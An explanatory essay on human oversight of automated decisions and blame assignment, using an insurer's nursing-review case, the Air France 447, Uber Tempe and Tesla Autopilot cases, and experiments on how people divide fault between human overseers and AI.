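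Green's proposal is hard to carry out because an agency cannot easily measure how well people oversee a system it has not started to use. It could first run the system for a few months without letting its recommendations take effect, and give reviewers probes mixed in with realistic cases at the planned pace. This would delay a useful system, which is harmful if the current process makes more mistakes than the new one would. A few months of testing still seems reasonable for a decision as serious as ending a patient's nursing.

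### When a check fails its tests

Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch only 10% of errors, or two of the 20 that occur each month. At 4.8 minutes a case, they spend 800 hours a month on 10,000 cases, or 400 hours for each error they catch. The insurer should change this arrangement, and it has several options.

| Option | Suits a check that fails because | Main drawback | Who answers for the next error |
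|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the check | Reviewers lack time, evidence, training or authority, and the deployer can supply it | The repair may not work, so reviewers need new probes | Whoever had to supply what was missing, or a reviewer who had it and did not use it |
| Narrow the system's use | Reviewers can check some cases well but not all of them | The organisation loses part of the saving | The deployer for automatic decisions, and reviewers for the cases they can properly check |
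| Use a technical safeguard | A simple rule can detect or limit the harm better than a person | It covers only faults that somebody foresaw | The people who designed, approved and tested the safeguard |
| Remove the check and accept liability | People add almost nothing, and errors are minor and reversible | The law may forbid it, and money may not repair the harm | The deployer |

The insurer should first find out why the check fails. More time or training can help only if the errors are visible on the reviewers' screens. Otherwise the insurer has to change what reviewers see or choose another option. While it repairs the check, the insurer should stop the system from ending anyone's nursing, because patients would otherwise bear the risk of every failed attempt.

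Narrowing what reviewers check looks most promising here. Only about 1,000 recommendations a month, one in ten, would end a patient's nursing. If the insurer let recommendations to continue nursing take effect automatically, reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each of the others in 250 hours a month, less than a third of the time they spend now. The insurer would pay for some nursing that patients no longer need, and could estimate how much by auditing a small sample of the automatic approvals. It would still have to test the new arrangement, because reviewers with more time per case may not catch a larger share of the errors.

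A technical safeguard could work alongside this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage of the AI Act that favours, where appropriate, built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The insurer could build its software so that it cannot end nursing for anyone who has been in hospital in the past month, or cannot end it until two weeks after the patient is told. The waiting period would be especially useful because it would give patients and their families time to object to errors that neither a rule nor a reviewer had caught.

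Removing the human check would at least make it clear that the system made the decision. This is reasonable for a system that sorts incoming letters, where a mistake delays a reply by a day and staff can correct it. It would be a poor choice for the insurer, because compensation cannot undo a fall and data protection law restricts fully automated decisions based on health data. Once the new rules apply, deployers in the EU also could not remove all human oversight from a high-risk system.

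Whatever the insurer decides, it should update the written duties and the log on the same day. If it starts making decisions automatically but the software still records a reviewer's name beside each one, the next investigator will find records of approvals that no reviewer gave.

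## Investigating a failure when someone could have intervened

After the man's fall, the insurer's investigator has little to start with except the reviewer's name in a log. If the investigator writes "human error" and closes the file, that finding may be true, but it will not explain why the reviewer missed the fault, whether a colleague would have caught it, or what the insurer should change. The investigator should establish what the reviewer could see, how often anyone had used the check, how well similar reviewers would have done, who knew that the check was weak, and who benefits if the inquiry ends with her.

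### What the overseer could see and do

The investigator should begin with what was on the reviewer's screen, because this evidence disappears first. A supplier may update the model within days of a failure, and a developer may redesign the page. The insurer should save the patient's file, the version of the model and the screen as it was at the moment of approval. The investigator can then draw up a timeline that leaves out anything learned later. If the nurse's note about the man's breathing reached the file an hour after the approval, the reviewer could not have read it.

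The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how much this step can change an account. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing through the system, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers reported human error. But Elish explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them.

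Next, the investigator should find out how often anyone had used the check by looking at the whole team's overrides, probe results and drills. If no reviewer had stopped a recommendation to end nursing in two years, the reviewer in this case would have had to do something none of her colleagues had done in that time, perhaps without knowing whom to call or how her manager would react. If her colleagues rejected several such recommendations every month, she had plenty of examples to follow, and her own record needs more explanation.

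### The substitution test

In the substitution test, investigators imagine someone with similar training and experience in the same position and ask whether that person would have done better. Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors, proposed the test in the 1990s, and the psychologist James Reason made it widely known. If most comparable people would have made the same mistake, replacing the person who made it will not prevent it from happening again.

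The simplest version is to ask colleagues what they would have done. Their answers are unreliable, because they know how the case ended and which line of the notes mattered. The insurer can do better by using the man's file as a probe, which means changing the name and other recognisable details, placing the file in the ordinary queue, and seeing what other reviewers do at their normal pace. A test in a quiet room would be too easy. The radiologists in the breast screening study did much better in the laboratory than at work.

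The result is a proportion, and the investigator should not reduce it to a yes or no. If comparable reviewers catch 60% of errors like this one, four in ten would have missed the error in the man's case. Missing it is then weak evidence that the reviewer was careless, although a better reviewer might have caught it.

Small teams make the proportion hard to measure. The insurer has only four other reviewers, and even if half of all reviewers would miss the error, there is about a 6% chance that all four would catch it. If seven of ten reviewers missed it, the 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from about 40% to 89%. The insurer could borrow reviewers from another company, or test its own on several files with the same kind of omission.

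The test also compares a person with what others do, which may itself be unacceptable, and a larger sample doesn't remove this limit. If every reviewer in the office approves cases without opening the notes, the reviewer who approved the man's case behaved normally, but she still skipped a step she could have taken. The investigator then has to find out how the whole office came to work that way.

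### Who knew, and who gains

People inside an organisation have often known about a hazard long before it caused an accident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw this lesson from disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on what they knew. At Three Mile Island, the blocked pipe that started the accident had caused problems for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor.

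The insurer's investigator should look for complaints from patients, low probe scores, near misses and emails asking for more time per case, and record the date of each and who received it. A quality manager who reported a 10% catch rate in March is much less to blame than the operations director who read the report and had done nothing by June. The dates also show which warnings arrived after the failure, and nobody should be blamed for not acting on those.

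Finally, the investigator should ask who benefits from each explanation. If the inquiry blames only the reviewer, the supplier keeps its contract, the head of claims keeps the target of a hundred cases a day, and nobody has to pay for a redesign. The reviewer benefits if the inquiry blames only the system. When someone benefits from an explanation, the investigator has reason to look for evidence from somebody who does not, though the explanation may still be true.

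A useful default from Kroll and colleagues is to assume that a system's operators acted in good faith and used their best judgement with the information they had. They also point out that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, so the lack of a broken part does not show that the operator failed. The default is only a starting point, since some operators do neglect their duties.

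### Keeping the safety inquiry apart

A safety inquiry is meant to prevent future failures, while a liability proceeding decides who must pay or face punishment. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, states at the front of its *Final Report* (2012) on Air France flight 447 that it does not intend to apportion blame or liability. Under the EU rules it cites, a safety recommendation never creates a presumption of blame or liability.

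One reason to keep the investigation separate from discipline is to encourage candour. An overseer who expects her words to reach a disciplinary panel has good reason to leave out that she was tired, or that everyone skips the notes on Fridays. These may be the facts the organisation most needs. Air France applied a similar principle in a 1974 agreement with staff bodies, which barred it from using routine flight data to monitor individual pilots.

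A safety investigation also needs less proof than a criminal trial. The BEA could recommend changes because ice had "likely" blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. A criminal court needs more than a likely cause to convict anyone, and it must give the accused a chance to answer the evidence. An organisation that waited for that level of proof before making repairs could leave a dangerous system running for years.

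Investigators who keep safety findings separate from blame still cannot control how the public reads their report. Elish notes that in 2012, American news coverage of the BEA's work focused on the pilots. One CNN article repeated the BEA's phrase about a "total loss of cognitive control" and did not discuss the known sensor problem until its second half.

The insurer can copy the arrangement on a small scale by giving the safety review and any disciplinary case to different people. Both can use logs and saved screens, but what staff say in safety interviews should stay with the safety review. The insurer should put this rule in writing before a failure happens and acknowledge that a court could still demand the interview notes.

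### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m. because the readings were inconsistent. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, in turbulence and at night.

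According to the BEA, the pilots received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, although several of the aircraft's systems had detected the problem. The pilot flying raised the nose sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight. It then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The flight director's steering cues may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

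Later the warning became misleading. The software treated angle readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still in a deep stall. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise was set at take-off. Neither had trained for this, or for flying by hand, at high altitude.

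The BEA's review of 17 similar events is close to a substitution test. The other crews also found the situation hard to analyse. They rarely called for the correct procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they saw, but they kept control. In the incidents Air France identified in its own fleet, the nose never rose more than 7 degrees above level, while on flight 447 it was at about 15 degrees as the captain returned to the cockpit.

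Casner's simulator study supports the same conclusion, since most of the pilots who set off the stall warning then lowered the nose. A comparable crew would probably have been just as confused by the failure and might well have skipped the procedure, but most crews would probably not have held the aircraft in a stall. The evidence is therefore a reason to blame the pilots more for holding the stall than for their confusion or for skipping the procedure, although none of these comparisons reproduced the exact conditions of that night.

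The companies had known about the sensor problem for some time. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed on its A330 and A340 aircraft, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. The airline repeatedly asked Airbus for a solution. It interviewed most of the pilots involved and concluded in autumn 2008 that the incidents posed no immediate danger. In November it sent pilots a note that described the problem but did not repeat the procedure for dealing with it. Air France decided in April 2009 to replace the sensors on the whole fleet. The first new sensors arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

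The BEA's report listed the pilots' errors first, then attributed them to poor training, unclear displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*, a wire report in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that the BEA went further than expected in criticising the air safety establishment. The courts took much longer to reach a conclusion, and reversed it more than once. The dates below come from the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

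| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Investigating judges | Dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France |
| May 2021 | The appeal court's investigation chamber | Sent both companies to trial |
| April 2023 | Trial court | Acquitted both |
| May 2026 | Appeal court | Convicted both of involuntary manslaughter |

The courts disagreed mainly over causation. In 2023 the trial court found that the companies had been imprudent in some respects but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The appeal court found that each of their faults had made an indirect but certain contribution.

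In *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court found that Airbus had not provided a message explaining the sensor failure or introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, and that it had underestimated the danger and been slow to inform airlines. It also found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of their reports of earlier incidents. The court rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

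The judges' reasoning depends on what the pilots would have done with better information. They held that a clear message in the first seconds would have allowed the crew to react properly. This is plausible but hard to be certain of, since the two pilots did not respond to a stall warning for 54 seconds. The argument about training is stronger, because better training could have changed how they understood that warning.

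The court also faulted Airbus for classifying the sensor failure as "major" when a more serious category would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. In this it disagreed with the European Aviation Safety Agency, whose test pilots had re-examined the failure in a simulator after the crash and confirmed the rating. The BEA was more cautious, because the rating relied on assumptions about pilots' behaviour that had not held on flight 447.

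According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the appeal court called Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. This was a finding of criminal responsibility and does not mean that the pilots flew correctly. The pilots had died and were not on trial, and the court described the companies' contribution as indirect.

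Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus (2026) objects that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the acquittal and the prosecution's position at the first trial. At the second trial, prosecutors asked for the maximum fine. Air France points out that earlier decisions twice ruled out its criminal liability. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible if that court found fault with the ruling, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

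The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the conviction. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union argues that the accident was more than an isolated human error. It has an obvious interest in this view, but earlier incidents support it.

A Paris criminal court reached a similar result in September 2026, when it convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in Mali, which killed 116 people. According to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), the court found that negligent crew training had certainly contributed to the accident. The vice-president of a victims' association said the airline had tried to shift the blame onto the pilots. Spanish judges had dismissed a case over the same crash.

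### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down shortly before the impact.

The car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo would otherwise have been expected to stop in time. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency but had not designed the system to alert her when she needed to.

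The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final findings in November 2019. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little to prevent them from becoming complacent. Uber could have checked recordings of its drivers but rarely did. Some months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each test car.

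In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's supervision, a county prosecutor decided that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In the substitution test, it is fairer to compare Vasquez with other people paid to sit alone for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself than with an attentive driver, who would pass easily. Uber could have used its recordings to see how often these operators looked away, and acted on what it found. If many did, Vasquez's lapse was the predictable result of how the job was set up. She would still deserve some blame, because she needed no unusual skill or authority to keep her eyes off a phone.

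The NTSB's findings also suggest how the company could have run the check better. Regular reviews of the recordings could have caught distraction before anyone died, and a second employee could have watched the road or the driver. The driver had no power to put either measure in place herself.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

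In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, though McGee had settled separately with the victims' side and was not a defendant at the trial. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share, nearly five times the compensatory damages.

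The plaintiffs did not dispute that McGee had been distracted, but they argued that Tesla had made this kind of misuse too easy. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* identifies two main alleged defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and its methods for keeping drivers attentive were inadequate. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the car could do. Suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash show why investigators should secure such records early.

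Tesla says that McGee alone was to blame and that the car had no defect. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal add in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features. They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might also have made cars brake for dangers that did not exist.

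The claim about other cars applies the substitution test to the product, replacing the Tesla with another 2019 model. It has the same weakness as the test for people, because a whole industry can be less careful than it should be. Florida law also allows plaintiffs to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The business groups have a stronger point about McGee's foot on the accelerator, since a driver who is controlling the car's speed has less reason to think the car is in charge.

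In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues mainly against the punitive damages. It says a company should not face them if it met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk and bore less of the fault than someone else. In 2025, a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a case the group considers very similar. The appeal could therefore remove most of the damages without changing the finding that Tesla was partly responsible.

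The identity of the victims mattered a great deal. Most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers. According to Marquette University Law School, in most American states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing, even if the same jury had reached the same view of Tesla's design.

### Where the cases fit the moral crumple zone

The Tempe case fits Elish's idea best in its outcome. Uber decided how many people sat in the car, whether its emergency braking worked and how closely anyone supervised the driver, but only the driver was convicted of a crime. Days after the crash, before investigators had published even their preliminary report, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault. The case fits less well if the term implies an almost helpless operator. Vasquez could see the road and brake, and the NTSB thought doing so would probably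 have made a difference.

Many news reports about Flight 447 in 2012 concentrated on the pilots, but the appeal court blamed the companies in 2026. That correction took nearly 17 years from the crash, and the ruling may be overturned on the next appeal. It could help the reputations of the pilots, who died in the crash.

Benavides fits the idea less well. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, who had plainly neglected the road, but still made the manufacturer pay a large sum, so blaming the driver did not protect the technology. The driver's share of the fault was also not obviously out of proportion to his control, since he could have stopped looking for the phone.

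The pattern also depends partly on who could be punished or sued. In France the pilots were dead, so only the companies could face a criminal trial. In Tempe the driver was alive to be charged, and prosecutors had already declined to charge the company. In Florida the driver had settled, which left Tesla as the defendant. An insurer that counts convictions or damages to decide who caused a failure would partly be measuring who was available to prosecute or sue.

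Elish argues that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An organisation can reduce this risk by not naming a culprit in its first statement. It can still stop the system, help the victims and take the overseer off duty on full pay while it investigates.

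The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, calls for the same restraint. It killed about 120 children during a war in which the United States used AI to help select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) describes claims of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Anyone citing the case as evidence should first check whether official findings have appeared, and what they show about the information available to the people who approved the strike.

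## How jurors, colleagues and overseers assign blame

A good investigation of the man's fall would show what the reviewer could see and whether her colleagues would have done better. Jurors, managers, colleagues and the reviewer herself then decide how much to blame her. Experiments suggest that people readily blame whoever was responsible for a human check, even if that person had little chance of doing it well. The experiments don't show whether such blame is justified.

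### How an unused check becomes a ground for blame

The process probably has four steps. No experiment has tested them all together, but there is some evidence for each.

Blame starts with a formal duty, such as the insurer's rule that a reviewer must approve every recommendation, because the duty gives people a standard to judge her by. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. They used a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which blame for an accidental harm depends on whether a person had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When two parties had both contributed to a harm by accident, the one who met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% expected by chance.

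Being able to intervene may be enough for people to think someone has a duty to do so. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 people about a hospital AI that wrongly gives low priority to a patient, who then dies. In the first, people blamed a nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only had to step in when necessary. They blamed her far less when the system ran without human oversight. The difference was more than 1.39 in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of answers and counts as large from 0.8.

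Breaking a rule can also make someone look like the cause of a harm. *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. When the receptionist needs a pen and none are left, people say the professor caused the problem. An overseer who skips a required check also breaks a rule, and can look like the cause of the harm for the same reason.

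After the harm, people imagine how events could have gone differently, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. Some alternatives come to mind more easily than others. In an example by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his plane left on time, the other that his left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone expects the second man to be more upset, because it is easier to imagine him catching his plane. It is just as easy to imagine the reviewer pressing "reject". Imagining the insurer buying a better system or hiring more reviewers is harder, because many decisions would have to change, made by managers whose names are not in the log.

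People can easily imagine an alternative that would have been very hard to achieve. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

Hindsight then makes the warning look obvious. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had ended judged that ending more likely than people who did not know. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to make jurors excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality that looks obvious even to them after someone has shown them where it is. The line about the man's breathing trouble would look just as obvious once a lawyer had highlighted it.

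Finally, the log is evidence of the reviewer's inaction. It records her approval, but not how many other cases she had to finish that morning. The log can be more damaging if the AI gave a correct warning. According to *Radiologist burnout* (2026), some institutions keep permanent records of what the AI found on each image, so a lawyer could show jurors the AI's mark beside a report that does not mention it. When a reviewer rarely rejects anything, the log also shows thousands of approvals without a rejection, which jurors may take as evidence that she habitually didn't look.

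### Handoffs from a machine and from a person

In Avery's first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 accounts of crashes that followed a handoff from a car's AI to its driver. The accounts varied in how difficult the situation was, how recently the driver had practised and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated each crash from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's fault). The average rating was 12.5, and every account averaged below 28.

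Two more groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that made it, and gave averages of 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. Another 35 people gave much the same answer to separate questions about who caused the crash, who deserved blame and who should be legally liable.

These ratings show that people blame drivers heavily, but not that they do so because the other party is a machine. In every account the driver had control when the crash happened, sometimes for half an hour or more. A later experiment with 130 people compared machine and human advisers directly. Participants read about a judge who had to review every bail recommendation but rarely departed from one. Half read that the recommendations came from an AI, and half that they came from a human expert.

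Participants read a case in which an adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Researchers later suspected racial bias. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI. On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's fault), the average rating was 37.6 with an AI adviser and 46.8 with a human one. The effect was modest (d = 0.41), and the true gap could plausibly be between about 1 and 17 points.

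Avery then tested whether information could reduce the bias. Of 80 new participants, half also read about research showing that handoffs disadvantage the person who receives them. Their average was 49.4, against 38.3 for the rest (d = 0.48), so they divided the fault about equally between the judge and the AI. In court, the other side would challenge such one-sided information. The information also seems to have affected people differently, because the answers of those who read it were more spread out. Avery suggests that some may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in this position often perform badly.

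### Working beside an AI

In Avery's experiments the person acted last. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They described an employee who approves bank loans in a team with either a colleague or an AI. An internal inquiry blames the team for an error, such as discrimination against applicants, but does not reveal which member made it. In four experiments, 1,801 people divided the responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged somebody else.

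| Experiment | Whose responsibility | Partner is a colleague | Partner is an AI | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | One's own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee's | 51.4 | about 65 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | One's own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
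| 4 | One's own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. They did this even when it meant accepting more responsibility themselves, although the scenario gave them no reason to think the error was theirs.

According to Avery, people look for someone capable of moral wrongdoing and do not see the AI that way. Nyilasy and colleagues found more support for a different explanation, that people think the AI has less freedom to choose. In the second experiment, ratings of each member's autonomy accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect. In the fourth, ratings of the partner's mind, including the ability to tell right from wrong, did not explain the effect. The evidence for the autonomy explanation is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy on the same kind of scale as responsibility, with the same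 two parties at its ends.

Such a scale also lets people blame the human more only by blaming the AI less, so it cannot show whether they judged the human more harshly or the AI more leniently.

### When blame follows the mistake

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using scenarios in which humans and machines acted independently in driving, medicine and military operations. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

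Driving experiments may explain much of the disagreement. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with a main driver and a standby driver, each either human or machine. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course, but the standby driver took over and hit a pedestrian. Only the standby driver had made a mistake, and people blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a human or a machine.

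In other crashes, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both had made a mistake. The human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies, whether the human was the main driver or the standby. The gap was 3 to 11 points in three later studies.

Awad and colleagues also measured blame for each driver separately. In the first study, people gave the machine 68 points of blame when its partner was another machine, but only 57 or 53 when its partner was a human, depending on which of them was the main driver. The machine had behaved in exactly the same way each time, so much of the bias consists of leniency towards the machine.

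When a seldom-used check fails, the system has usually produced a faulty output that the overseer did not stop. Because both have made mistakes, the overseer should expect the larger share of blame. If she instead overrode a correct output and caused harm, only she would have made a mistake, and people would probably blame her just as they would blame a machine that alone was at fault.

People may look first for a mistake and, if only one party made one, blame that party. If both did, or nobody can tell, people may shift blame towards whoever seems freer to have acted differently, usually the human. This would explain most of the results. Meier and colleagues may have found no such shift because the machines in their scenarios acted autonomously. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so this explanation is still a guess.

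One result from the second hospital experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* does not fit it well. Participants who read about a poorly designed triage system blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. The experiment did not vary how much time or authority the nurse had, so people might still excuse an overseer who plainly could not act.

### Where the machine's share goes

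A court cannot order an AI system to pay, so jurors have to assign any fault they would give it to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to divide fault among a victim, the company that deployed an AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked for a new division.

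When jurors divided fault without the AI, they often moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim. This happened in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). Some of this is expected, since jurors may increase everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, extra fault still went to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). One participant first gave 40% to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

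The users in these cases were not overseers, but the results suggest that neither an insurer nor a reviewer can assume jurors will treat a system's mistakes as the insurer's own.

### Doctors who disagree with the AI

Radiologists face a version of the reviewer's problem in which the AI may have been right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 study of this problem by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The results below are for a missed brain bleed.

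| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The man's reviewer most resembles the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, because she accepted a faulty recommendation. Half of the jurors still found against that radiologist, so agreeing with the AI was far from a complete defence. Telling jurors how often the AI missed things helped the radiologist considerably. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it does not.

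Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether changing how a radiologist works can reduce blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read one of two versions of a case. In both versions, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

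The study does not show why the extra reading helped. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or for forming an independent view first. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too, as the insurer's system did.

A practice that reduces blame does not necessarily reduce mistakes. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate overall. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading and improve its position in court without making its patients safer.

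Professionals can judge disagreement with an AI much as the public does. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's treatment advice and then harms the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

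Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision about a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who rejected the advice scored about 0.7 points lower than those who accepted it among both American adults and German physicians, and 0.5 points lower among German adults. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice as about equally reasonable.

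Doctors who rejected the standard dose must have been penalized partly for departing from normal practice. But people judged a doctor who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice to be about as reasonable as one who ignored the AI and gave the standard dose. They seem to treat an AI's recommendation as a justification in its own right.

This gives overseers a reason to agree with the system. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, said the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI are so serious that they discourage radiologists from disagreeing with it. Patients then undergo follow-up tests they may not need. In the insurer's case, the same fear would lead reviewers to approve recommendations they doubt, making overrides even rarer.

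### How responsible overseers feel

An overseer's own sense of responsibility depends on whether she has a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject all those available. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash.

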